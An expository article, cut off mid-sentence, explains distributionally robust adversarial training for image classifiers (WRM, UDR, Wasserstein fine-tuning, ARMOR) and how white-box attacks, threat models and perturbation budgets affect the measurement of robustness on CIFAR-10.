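# Testing distributionally robust adversarial training against white-box attacks

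## Adversarial examples, distributional robustness and what an attack can show

Distributionally robust adversarial training is a way of training classifiers, mostly neural networks that label images, to keep working when someone tampers with their inputs. It is one of several defences against adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network labels them wrongly. The more common defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images that have each been altered, up to a fixed limit, in whatever way most increases the network's error. The distributionally robust version limits only the average alteration over the whole data set, so some images can be altered much more than others. Most of the evidence on whether this makes the trained classifier harder to fool comes from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full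 knowledge of how the network works.

### The classifier and its attacker

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each), and a network trained on it returns ten scores. A loss function turns the scores and the true label y into a single number, which is low when the true label scores far above the rest. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the average loss.

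An attacker changes the image and leaves the model's weights fixed. The attacker uses the input gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss fastest. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large increase in the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in the field, takes many small steps of this kind.

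The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it, so a budget is hard to interpret without its norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value shift by about 3% of its range. Shifting every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by that full amount produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74.

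Attackers also differ in what they know. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He et al., 2025) uses the standard division between white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the network, and black-box attackers, who have limited knowledge of it or none. A white-box attacker can compute the input gradient exactly from the weights, while a black-box attacker might only be able to submit images and see the outputs. White-box access is the stricter test because a white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can.

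### Two training objectives

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of E_P [ max of ℓ(θ; x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

where ℓ is the loss, P is the distribution of labelled images (in practice the training set, with equal weight on every image) and E_P is the average over P. The maximum sits inside the average. For each image separately, it picks out the worst version within ε, and this rule, the same limit for every input, is the pointwise threat model. Distributionally robust training moves the maximum outside:

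min over θ of max of E_Q [ ℓ(θ; x, y) ] over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε

In distributionally robust training, the adversary chooses an entire distribution Q within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data distribution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) presents this objective alongside that of standard adversarial training. Its method, WRM, replaces the hard limit on distance with a penalty for moving the data, weighted by a fixed coefficient. A later framework, UDR, learns that coefficient during training.

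The Wasserstein distance measures the effort of turning one distribution into another. Picture each image as a small heap of probability. A transport plan specifies how much probability travels from each image in P to each image in Q, and every bit of it pays a cost equal to the distance travelled, raised to the power p. The cheapest plan determines the distance:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over π of E_π [ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p)

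Here π ranges over all plans that start from P and end at Q, and d is the distance between a labelled image z and its destination z′. With p = 1 the budget limits the mean distance moved, and with p = 2 it limits the root mean square. Sinha and colleagues make the distance infinite when the labels differ, so the adversary can alter a picture of a cat but cannot relabel it as a dog.

Some other measures of the distance between distributions would be useless here, because adversarial examples are images that do not appear in the data. An adversary under a limit on Kullback-Leibler divergence, for instance, could make the hard images in the data set more common but could not introduce new ones. Sinha and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein ball (all the distributions within a given Wasserstein distance) does include distributions over new images.

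Pointwise adversarial training is a special case of Wasserstein distributionally robust training, with p = ∞. As p grows, the Wasserstein distance depends more on the probability that moves furthest. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that at p = ∞ only the largest distance matters, however little probability moves that far. A W∞ ball of radius ε therefore contains the distributions an adversary can reach without moving anything further than ε. Because moving one image doesn't limit how far another can move, the adversary does best by maximising the loss on each image independently. The average of those maxima is the pointwise training objective.

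*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Some condition is needed in general, because there are several ways to formalise an adversary. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares adversaries who move points by a fixed function, by a random rule or by perturbing whole distributions, and examines when the resulting risks are equal. This difficulty does not arise on a finite test set, because there are finitely many images to maximise over.

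Both objectives average a loss, whereas a robustness test counts errors. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a differentiable stand-in for the error count, but lower cross-entropy does not always mean fewer errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) shows that with ten labels, a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log 10, about 2.30, if the true label scores only slightly higher than the others. A wrong prediction can have one as low as log 2, about 0.69. The paper proves that for every positive radius there are a data set and two classifiers such that one classifier has perfect robust accuracy and the other has almost none, yet the first has the higher worst-case cross-entropy. The theorem allows any conceivable scoring function, but the paper also reports pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two criteria rank in opposite orders.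 Errors under attack therefore need to be counted directly, even when the training objective is low.

### Five images and three budgets

Suppose a classifier labels all five images in a test set correctly, and their distances to the nearest point it gets wrong are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) calls this the distance to misclassification. It is all we need to know about each image to count the errors an attacker can cause. Suppose the attacker's budget is 8.

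The pointwise attacker can move each image by at most 8. This is enough to get the first three misclassified, including the one that needs a move of exactly 8, but the last two are still classified correctly. Accuracy drops to 2/5, or 40%. Much of the allowance is wasted, because the first image needed only 2 of its 8 units and 8 units were not enough for either of the last two.

A W1 budget lets the attacker pool those allowances. A mean distance of 8 over five images gives a total of 40 units. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that finding the worst-case allocation is a fractional knapsack problem, in which items can be divided, so the attacker starts with the images that need the least movement to be misclassified. The first four need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 units. The fifth needs 20, but only 10 remain, so the attacker moves half of its probability mass. The error is then (4 + 0.5)/5 = 90%, and accuracy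 is 10%.

Moving half an image means moving half of its probability. The fifth image has probability 1/5 in the original data. In the attacked distribution, the original image and its adversarial version each have probability 1/10. If the attacker had to move whole images, accuracy in this example would fall only to 20%. The greedy rule splits at most one image, so splitting matters a lot here but hardly at all on a test set of 10,000, where one image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

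With a W2 budget, the mean squared distance may not exceed 8² = 64, which gives a total of 320 squared units across the five images. Moving the first three images uses 4 + 16 + 64 = 84, leaving 236. Moving the fourth takes 16² = 256, so the attacker moves only 236/256, or about 92.2%, of its mass. The fifth image stays where it is. The error is 3.922/5 = 78.4% and accuracy is 21.6%. Because distances are squared, moving the image at 16 uses 64 times as much of the budget as moving the image at 2, compared with eight times as much under W1.

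| Distance to misclassification | Share fooled, pointwise | Share fooled, W1 | Distance spent, W1 | Share fooled, W2 | Squared distance spent, W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 64 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 0.922 | 236 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 | 40 | 3.922 of 5 | 320 |
| Accuracy left | 40% | 10% | | 21.6% | |

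A duality result used by Ho-Nguyen and Wright shows that no W1 attacker can do better. For any positive number t, the worst-case error is at most εt plus the average of max(0, 1 − t·d), where d is each image's distance to misclassification. With t = 1/20, the first term is 8/20 = 0.4 and the second is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/5 = 0.5. They add up to 0.9, which is the error the attacker achieved. A proved upper bound like this on the worst-case error or loss is called a certificate. This one is easy to obtain because the distances are given, but nobody knows them for a real network.

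At equal radius, the strongest possible W1 attack is at least as strong as the strongest W2 attack, which is at least as strong as the strongest W∞ attack. This follows from a short proof by Kuhn and colleagues that W_p never decreases as p grows, so the W1 ball contains the W2 ball, which contains the W∞ ball. Le and colleagues measured the differences on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, by attacking it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a radius of 8/255 in L∞. The network's accuracy was 84.59% on clean images, and the lowest accuracy their attacks reached was 55.54% under W∞, 25.19% under W2 and 12.89% under W1. The weights and nominal budget were the same in all three cases, so a claim that a model is "robust at 8/255" can't be interpreted without the threat model.

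### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Under the pointwise threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. Experimenters measure accuracy under attack, the share that the classifier still gets right under a particular attack. This is never lower than robust accuracy and can be much higher.

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, since anyone can measure the altered image's distance from the original and run it through the network to see the wrong label. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. Searches do miss some, because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the standard piecewise-linear units,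 so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Because some images that survive an attack may still be vulnerable, robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the upper bound that each attack supplies with the lower bound that certification methods aim to provide on accuracy against every permitted attack.

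A weak search can inflate measured accuracy. Suppose that, in the five-image example, the attack misses the error 8 units from the third image and finds only one at 10. The pointwise attacker then fools only two of the three vulnerable images, and measured accuracy rises from 40% to 60% although the classifier has not changed.

With a shared budget, an attack can also fall short by dividing the budget badly. An attacker who knew all five distances but moved no image by more than 8 units would stay well inside the W1 limit and report 40%, when the true figure is 10%. In practice, even papers that used distributional threats to motivate their training methods evaluated the trained networks with pointwise attacks, as Bai and colleagues observed in 2023. Such an evaluation is a good test of pointwise robustness but may be a very loose measure of distributional robustness.

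The measured accuracy of the same ResNet-18 varied by about three percentage points with the choice of attack. Le and colleagues ran five pointwise attacks on it at 8/255, which left accuracies of 58.60%, 58.39%, 57.61%, 56.01% and 55.54%. The network's robust accuracy on those images is a fixed number no higher than 55.54%, and the other four figures are looser upper bounds on it. Computing time does not fully explain the differences, since the strongest attack took 104 minutes and the one that came within half a point of it took only two minutes.

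Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so scores alone may not show which of two training methods is better. If a network from ordinary adversarial training keeps 45% accuracy under some attack and a distributionally robust one keeps 50%, the true values could be 44% and 49%, in which case the new method works. They could also be 44% and 30%, in which case the attack missed many of the second network's adversarial examples. Low scores are easier to interpret, since a network that falls to 10% under a valid attack has at most 10% robust accuracy, however it was trained. An attack can therefore refute a claim of robustness, but it supports one only to the extent that we have reason to think its search was effective.

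The search can fail because of gradient masking, in which the network's input gradients are misleading or provide almost no useful information, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. An attack that relies on those gradients then stalls, so accuracy under attack stays high and overstates the network's robustness.

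## What the training methods optimise

Training methods described as distributionally robust differ in the norm they use, whether the images share a perturbation budget, and whether that budget is fixed in advance. These choices determine which attack is a fair test. For a method that trains against a Wasserstein ball, the matching target is the highest error rate over all distributions in the ball, which Le and colleagues call the Wasserstein robust classification error. The methods below all minimise a surrogate loss instead, and most only approximate its worst case.

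### WRM: a fixed price for moving an image

WRM starts from a duality result. Let c(z, z0) be the cost of moving a labelled image from z0 to z, and let the adversary choose any distribution Q whose transport cost from the data distribution P is at most ρ. If the loss and the cost are continuous, then

max of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; z) ] over all Q with W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ  =  min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[ φ_γ(θ; z0) ] }

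where φ_γ(θ; z0) = max over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0) }

The left side is a search over distributions, and the right side is a search over one number, γ, with a separate search around each image. The adversary may move an image any distance, but the objective subtracts γ times the transport cost from the loss, so the adversary stops where moving further would increase the penalty more than the loss.

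Sinha and colleagues then drop the search over γ, fixing it before training and minimising the average of φ_γ. They therefore no longer choose the radius the network trains against. Training determines it, as the average transport cost of the worst-case moves. Because their transport cost is the squared L2 distance, this radius is a mean squared distance, and its square root is a W2 radius.

The training loop has three steps:

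1. Draw an image z0 from the training set.
2. Starting at z0, climb the penalised loss ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0) by gradient ascent on the pixels. Sinha and colleagues take 15 steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the resulting image with respect to the weights, and take an ordinary descent step.

PGD-AT has the same structure, except that it projects the image back into a ball of radius ε after each ascent step, whereas WRM relies on the penalty to limit how far the image moves. The weight update treats the worst-case image as fixed, even though it shifts when the weights change. This is harmless if the ascent has reached a unique maximum, because the penalised loss is flat there and a small shift in the image has no first-order effect.

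If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, the loss curves upwards by at most L in any direction. The penalty curves downwards, and if the cost has a curvature of at least 1, any γ above L makes the penalised loss strongly concave. It then has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. The plain squared distance has a curvature of 2, so γ > L/2 is enough.

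A one-dimensional example shows how the penalty weight γ limits the adversary. Let the loss around an image be az + z², so that L = 2, and let the penalty for moving the image by z be γz². The penalised loss is az − (γ − 1)z², which for γ > 1 peaks at z = a/(2(γ − 1)). With a slope a of 1, the adversary moves the image by 1 when γ = 1.5, by 0.25 when γ = 3 and by 0.05 when γ = 11. At γ = 3, it moves an image with a slope of 4 by 1, four times as far as an image with a slope of 1. The adversary therefore moves some images further than others, as a distributional adversary should. For γ below 1 there is no peak, and the adversary pushes the image to the edge of the permitted pixel range.

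The example also shows the method's main difficulty. A penalty γ large enough to make the search reliable allows the adversary only small changes. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that this conflict is severe for neural networks. Even bounds on how fast a network's output can change reach the order of 10⁶ for AlexNet, an early image network, and bounding L, which concerns the second derivative, is generally no easier. A γ chosen to exceed such a bound would keep the adversarial images so close to the originals that WRM would be almost the same as ordinary training. Values of γ that allow a strong adversary are much smaller than L, so the guarantee no longer holds. Sinha and colleagues accept that for large perturbations WRM is a heuristic like the others.

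For networks built from ReLUs, no γ is large enough to guarantee a single peak. A ReLU returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and no finite L can bound how fast the slope changes there. For example, two ReLUs can add up to |z|, and |z| − γz² has two separate peaks, at 1/(2γ) and −1/(2γ), for every positive γ. Raising γ brings the peaks closer together but never merges them. An ELU replaces the flat half of the ReLU with e^z − 1, whose slope at zero is 1, so the slope no longer jumps. A network of ELUs with given weights has a finite L, though it may be very large. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking whether γ is large enough by computing second derivatives at the training images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the condition held for 98% of the images at their main setting and failed for more than 10% when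 they halved γ.

The test that matches WRM is therefore a shared-budget L2 attack, with a mean squared distance equal to the radius reached in training. A pointwise L2 attack limited to the square root of that radius is weaker, so a network that withstands the shared-budget attack should withstand the pointwise one too. The objective guarantees much less about L∞ attacks. Sinha and colleagues also tried a squared L∞ cost, but subtracting it does not add downward curvature in every direction, and they had to use a heuristic for the inner search.

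### UDR: a price that adapts

Another drawback of a fixed γ, as Bai and colleagues point out, is that it may be the right penalty for some budget but far from right for the one an experimenter has in mind. A fixed γ also makes each image's search independent of the others. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, adjust the penalty during training instead. Their framework, UDR, also covers TRADES and MART, two widely used relatives of PGD-AT.

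Write h(x) for the network's predicted probabilities on image x, p_y(x) for the probability it gives the true label, CE for cross-entropy and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two sets of predictions. For each image, the pointwise methods minimise

PGD-AT: CE(h(x), y) + β · max of CE(h(x′), y)

TRADES: CE(h(x), y) + β · max of KL(h(x′), h(x))

MART: BCE(h(x), y) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · max of KL(h(x′), h(x))

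with every maximum taken over images x′ within ε of x. The number β sets the weight of robustness against clean accuracy. (Many versions of PGD-AT leave out the clean term.) The TRADES adversary ignores the true label and looks for the nearby image on which the predictions change most. MART gives more weight to images on which the network has little confidence in the true label, and its BCE term adds to cross-entropy a penalty on the most probable wrong label. All three train against a pointwise adversary, so the test they ought to pass is a pointwise attack at ε in the norm used for training.

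TRADES and MART compare the altered image with the original, so the loss needs both. Bui and colleagues therefore write each data point as a triple (x, x, y). The adversary may turn it into (x′, x″, y′), but the cost function is infinite if x″ differs from x or y′ from y, so only the first copy of the image can change.

To recover the pointwise methods, they choose a cost equal to the distance d up to ε and infinite beyond it. No affordable plan then moves any image further than ε, so the average distance can't exceed ε either, and the shared budget never binds. The proof makes the same point through the dual. With g as the loss and γ as the price, the dual objective is the average of

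max of { g(x′) + γ(ε − d(x′, x)) } over all x′ within ε of x

Because d is at most ε, the added term is never negative, so the dual is never below the pointwise objective. The added term vanishes as γ shrinks to 0, so the minimum over γ equals the pointwise objective. Bui and colleagues had to extend the duality theorem because the version they started from assumes a finite cost. For MART, their result covers a slight variant that uses a different loss to generate adversarial images.

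UDR's own adversary comes from softening this cost. Beyond ε, the cost rises steeply instead of jumping to infinity:

ĉ(x, x′) = d if d < ε, and ε + (d − ε)/τ otherwise

The temperature τ sets the steepness. Bui and colleagues recommend twice the attack's step size, which on CIFAR-10 gives τ = 4/255 and a slope of about 64 outside the ball. Moving an image by 9/255 then uses about 72/255, nearly nine times the average allowance of 8/255 per image, whereas an ordinary W1 adversary would use 9/255 for the same move. In theory, the UDR adversary is therefore much closer to a pointwise adversary than to a W1 one.

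For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It starts each image at a random point within ε. It then alternates a step that raises the loss with a step that pulls the image back towards the original, by an amount that grows with γ. There is no projection.
2. It replaces γ with γ − η_γ(ε − average ĉ), where η_γ is a small step size. If the batch has used less than its budget, the price falls and the next images can move further. If it has used more, the price rises.
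3. It updates the weights on the altered and clean images.

The penalty update is the only step in which one image's movement affects another's. Bui and colleagues show on a small synthetic two-dimensional dataset that points near the decision boundary move farther than ε, while distant points stay closer to their starting positions, as the method intends.

What happens on real images is less clear. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, about 78% of pixel changes were larger than ε, but none was larger than 1.1ε. This looks like a pointwise adversary with a radius about 10% larger. Bui and colleagues also report that γ tends to fall to 0 during training because the average distance stays below ε, which they plot for the synthetic problem. The two observations are hard to reconcile, because at γ = 0 there is no penalty on distance, and ten steps of 2/255 from a random start could move a pixel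 by as much as 28/255. The average L∞ distance they report for CIFAR-10, 0.034, is also above the budget of 0.031, which should increase γ. Either γ had not reached 0 on CIFAR-10 or something else in the implementation was limiting the movement.

UDR training also mixes norms. On CIFAR-10, the pull-back step uses L2 because the gradient of the L∞ norm affects only one pixel at a time, while the update to the penalty weight uses L∞ distance. For these reasons, the most appropriate tests of a UDR network are pointwise L∞ attacks at ε and slightly above it. A shared-budget attack tests the theory behind the method, but the training only loosely prepares the network for it.

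### Wasserstein fine-tuning: setting the budget directly

Bai and colleagues avoid the price altogether. Their 2025 method takes the TRADES objective and replaces the limit on each image with a W2 limit shared by the whole data set, with distances between images measured in L∞:

min over θ of E_P[ CE(f(x), y) ] + β · max of E_π[ L̃(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) denotes the network's scores and L̃ is the loss the adversary attacks. The maximum is over all transport plans π that start from the data and have a root mean square distance of at most ε.

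To approximate the maximum, they ask how fast the worst-case average loss V(ε) grows as the budget opens up from zero. The answer is

V(ε) = V(0) + εΥ + (terms much smaller than ε), with Υ = ( E_P ‖∇J‖₁² )^(1/2)

where J is the loss under attack and ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixels. The sensitivity Υ is the root mean square of that sum over the data set. This sum is roughly the rate at which an image's loss rises as all its pixels shift in their worst directions. An adversary with a fixed mean squared distance therefore gains most by making each image's shift proportional to its own sum, so the best move for an image is ε‖∇J‖₁/Υ.

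If two images have sums of 1 and 7, the mean of the squares is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so Υ = 5. With a budget of ε = 8/255, the first image moves by 1.6/255 and the second by 11.2/255. The mean squared distance is then (1.6² + 11.2²)/2 = 64 in units of (1/255)², which is equal to ε². The estimated gain in average loss is 5ε, compared with 4ε for a pointwise adversary that moves both images by 8/255.

The result requires only that the loss changes at a bounded rate, a weaker condition than the smoothness WRM needs. But it is a first-order approximation, accurate when ε is small. Bai and colleagues therefore use the W-PGD attack, dividing the budget into 20 smaller steps and recomputing the gradients after each.

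Applying this to every batch would be expensive, because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update. Before each batch they estimate Υ from a random 10% of the training set and blend the estimate into a running average. The batch then receives its own budget,

ε_B = ε · Υ_B / Υ

where Υ_B is the same sensitivity computed on the batch alone. If the weights stood still, these budgets would add up to a permitted attack on the full training set. A batch of fragile images gets a larger share, and the algorithm never has to compare images in different batches. The weights do move, of course, so in practice the total is only approximately right.

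The method also uses different losses for the attack and for training the network. The attack uses ReDLR. When the network is correct, this loss is minus the gap between the top two scores, divided by the gap between the first and third. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the right label on top give −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. When the network is wrong, ReDLR is 0 and flat, so the attack uses no more of its budget on images that are already misclassified. With cross-entropy, the adversary could keep increasing the loss by making a wrong answer worse. The network would learn nothing from the images it gets wrong if it were trained with ReDLR, so Bai and colleagues use cross-entropy to train the weights.

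The training methods fine-tune networks that already resist pointwise attacks, for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Before fine-tuning, either the last layer is randomised or a little noise is added to all the weights. Training against both threat models from scratch would need a third term in the objective and much more computing, and is left to future work. A fine-tuned network ought to resist a shared W2 budget of 8/255 in L∞ while keeping its pointwise robustness. However, the evaluation uses the same 20-step W-PGD attack and ReDLR loss as the training, so a network could do well partly because it was trained against that attack. Testing with a different shared-budget attack would be more informative.

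### Many adversarial versions of one image

WRM, UDR and the fine-tuning method each produce one altered image per original. In adversarial distributional training, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2020, the adversary instead chooses a probability distribution over altered versions of each image. An entropy term rewards it for spreading the probability out. Without that term, the adversary would put all the probability on the single worst version, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. Despite its name, the method uses no Wasserstein ball and shares no budget between images. Bui and colleagues therefore class its adversary as pointwise, and a pointwise attack is the right test.

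*Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) adds an entropy term to WRM's transport penalty. The worst case for each image is then a probability distribution over versions of it, in which a version's probability grows exponentially with its penalised loss. The paper's simplest algorithm samples from this distribution with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each of WRM's ascent steps. It runs several such sequences of steps from each image and averages their gradients to update the weights. Setting the entropy term to zero removes the noise and leaves WRM's inner steps.

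For a loss with a single peak, the cloud is a weaker adversary than WRM's, because the average loss over many versions can't exceed the highest loss among them. With several peaks the noise can help, because some walks may reach a high peak that plain ascent misses. Xu and Zhu also propose a version based on the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao flow, which removes unpromising walks and duplicates promising ones, and another in which the walks follow deterministic steps and influence each other's movement. The extra search takes time. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, training took 6,396 seconds with the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampler and 1,320 seconds with single-start ascent in the style of WRM.

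Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show a different weakness of single-start ascent: it can move points farther than necessary to reach the same adversarial distribution. In their two-dimensional example, ascent moves a point at (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and a point at (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. If the two points exchanged destinations, the adversarial points would be the same, but the sum would be 28.0. The average distance moved can therefore overstate the Wasserstein distance between the original and attacked data. This can't happen at the true optimum, so when it does happen, the search has not found the optimum.

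One of their remedies restarts each image's search from whichever candidate in the batch gives that image the highest penalised loss, then increases the loss from there. They prove that for any positive γ this approaches the global optimum as the batch grows, if the data come from a distribution with positive density everywhere. The other remedy trains a second network to move the images, built so that its output is always the gradient of a convex function. Such maps never waste transport in this way. Both methods keep WRM's squared L2 penalty, so it is also natural to test them under a shared L2 budget.

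A learned map can also be applied to images outside the training set. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) argues that this is an advantage of transport maps in general, because a worst-case distribution built only from training images yields only perturbations of those images.

### Moving images or reweighting them

Some distributionally robust methods reweight the training data without altering any images. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) presents ALSO, an optimiser whose adversary can only change how much each example, or group of examples, counts towards the loss. A KL penalty discourages the adversary from putting all the weight on one group. Reweighting is useful when some classes are rare or some sources of data are harder than others, but it gives no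 protection against adversarial examples by itself, because it cannot introduce new images. A white-box attack on the pixels is therefore the wrong test for a reweighting method unless the training also generates adversarial images.

ARMOR, a line of work by Birrell and co-authors, does both. It measures the distance from the data P to an attacked distribution Q in two stages, through an intermediate distribution η:

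D(Q ‖ P) = min over η of { D_f(η ‖ P) + C(η, Q) }

The f-divergence D_f (KL is one example) charges for reweighting the existing images, and the transport cost C charges for moving them. Both draw on one budget r. With KL, the worst-case loss equals

min over γ > 0 of { γr + γ log E_P[ exp(φ_γ/γ) ] }

where φ_γ is the same penalised maximum as in WRM. The exponential gives the images with the highest penalised losses the most influence. For two images with penalised losses of 1 and 3, a γ of 1 gives them weights of 12% and 88%. If the penalised losses stayed the same and γ rose to 4, the weights would be 38% and 62%.

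Birrell and Shen (2026) analyse this approach in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, covering both the hard pointwise ball and a soft version that penalises movement only beyond a radius. (UDR's soft version also penalises movement inside the ball.) For bounded losses that change at a limited rate, they show that the best achievable worst-case loss on n training images is, with high probability, close to its value on the full population. For transport alone, the probability that the gap exceeds t plus a term for the complexity of the model class is at most exp(−2nt²/b²) in each direction, where b bounds the loss. The combined method has a similar bound with extra terms, one of which depends on the frequency of the rarest class.

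These bounds apply to exact solutions of the min-max problem. They do not establish whether gradient ascent finds the worst-case images for a deep network, or whether the trained network is close to the optimum. The usual attack on a fixed test set perturbs the images but gives them all equal weight. It therefore measures the benefit of ARMOR's transport term, but captures the reweighting only through its effect on the network's trained parameters. A test against the full ARMOR adversary would also have to let the attacker reweight the images.

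## Matching threat models and perturbation budgets

Before running any attack, an evaluator has to choose the norm that measures a change, the size of the budget, and whether that budget limits every image or only the average. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The threat model also determines which attacks count as refutations. If a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger L2 change does not contradict the claim, however small the change is in L∞. Similarly, a successful L∞ attack on a network trained with WRM's squared L2 cost would show that the method has limited use but would not contradict the L2 guarantee.

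Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. In 2023, Bai and colleagues gave a rough conversion for CIFAR-10, in which changing a third of the pixel values by 4/255 produces an L2 change of about 0.5. But an L2 budget of 0.5 also allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 0.5, which an L∞ limit of 4/255 forbids. The L∞ limit allows a change of 4/255 to every pixel value, which has an L2 norm of about 0.87 and so exceeds the L2 budget.

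### Choosing ε for the rivals of a penalty method

PGD-AT needs an ε before training starts, whereas WRM has only the penalty γ, so a comparison needs a rule for choosing the rival's ε. Sinha and colleagues train WRM first, run its adversary on the finished network and measure how far the training images move. For rivals trained in L2, they set

ε² = average of ‖x′ − x‖₂²

which makes ε the root mean square distance. For rivals trained in L∞, they use the plain mean:

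ε = average of ‖x′ − x‖∞

Suppose WRM's adversary moves three points by 0, 1 and 3 units. The mean distance is 4/3 ≈ 1.33, the root mean square is √(10/3) ≈ 1.83, and the maximum is 3. The table shows how much movement using each of these values as ε would allow a pointwise adversary that moved all three points by the full ε.

| Matching rule | ε for the rival | Total distance allowed | Total squared distance allowed |
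|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Root mean square | 1.83 | 5.48 | 10 |
| Maximum | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| WRM's own adversary | none | 4 (used) | 10 (used) |

Matching by the mean gives PGD-AT the weakest adversary. Training against a weaker adversary usually preserves clean accuracy but makes the network more vulnerable to strong attacks, so this rule tends to favour WRM at large attack budgets and PGD-AT on clean images. Matching by the maximum has the opposite effect, because PGD-AT then trains against an adversary that can make every move WRM's adversary made and can also move the other two points by 3 units.

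The root mean square is the natural choice for WRM because it gives both adversaries the same W2 radius. WRM's adversary can still divide its budget unevenly across points, which is the feature the comparison is meant to test. The three rules give the same result when every point moves equally far, and differ more as the distances become more uneven.

Comparisons with L∞ rivals are complicated by the change of norm. Sinha and colleagues note that L2 adversaries tend to concentrate on some of the pixels, which makes their L∞ distances relatively large. For example, an L2 change of length 1 spread evenly over 49 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels alters each of them by 1/7. An L∞ rival with ε = 1/7 may alter all 784 pixels by that amount, for an L2 length of 4. Changing the norm therefore raises the rival's budget, while taking the mean lowers it, so it is hard to tell which method the rule favours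 overall.

All of these rules also depend on the finished WRM network. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the adversary moves a point by a/(2(γ − 1)), where a is the slope of the loss. If training halves the slope, it also halves the distance and the ε used to train the rival network. Rival networks therefore train against a weaker adversary when WRM flattens the loss more. When Sinha and colleagues used the same penalty to attack networks trained by different methods, the average distances differed by orders of magnitude, and images moved least on the WRM network. Attacking two networks with the same γ therefore does not give them the same budget, so a fair test fixes the distance instead.

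The choice of γ can matter more than the matching rule. Bui and colleagues trained WRM on CIFAR-10 with six different penalties. Accuracy under PGD was 15.3% with γ = 5 and 47.5% with γ = 0.1, but clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 71.6%. PGD-AT reached 46.0% under attack and 86.4% on clean images, so WRM's accuracy under attack can be far below PGD-AT's or slightly above it, depending on γ.

One remedy is to train each method at several strengths and compare networks with similar clean accuracy, which avoids converting γ into ε. In this experiment, WRM with γ = 1 is the closest match to PGD-AT, with 86.7% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was only 33.9%, about 12 points below PGD-AT's. The attack used L∞, the norm used to train PGD-AT, so a fair evaluation of WRM would also need an L2 attack.

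### Pointwise and distributional results at the same radius

For a given radius, the pointwise worst case never exceeds the distributional one, because an attacker with a shared budget can make every move available to a pointwise attacker. For WRM's squared cost c, with ρ = ε², Sinha and colleagues write this as

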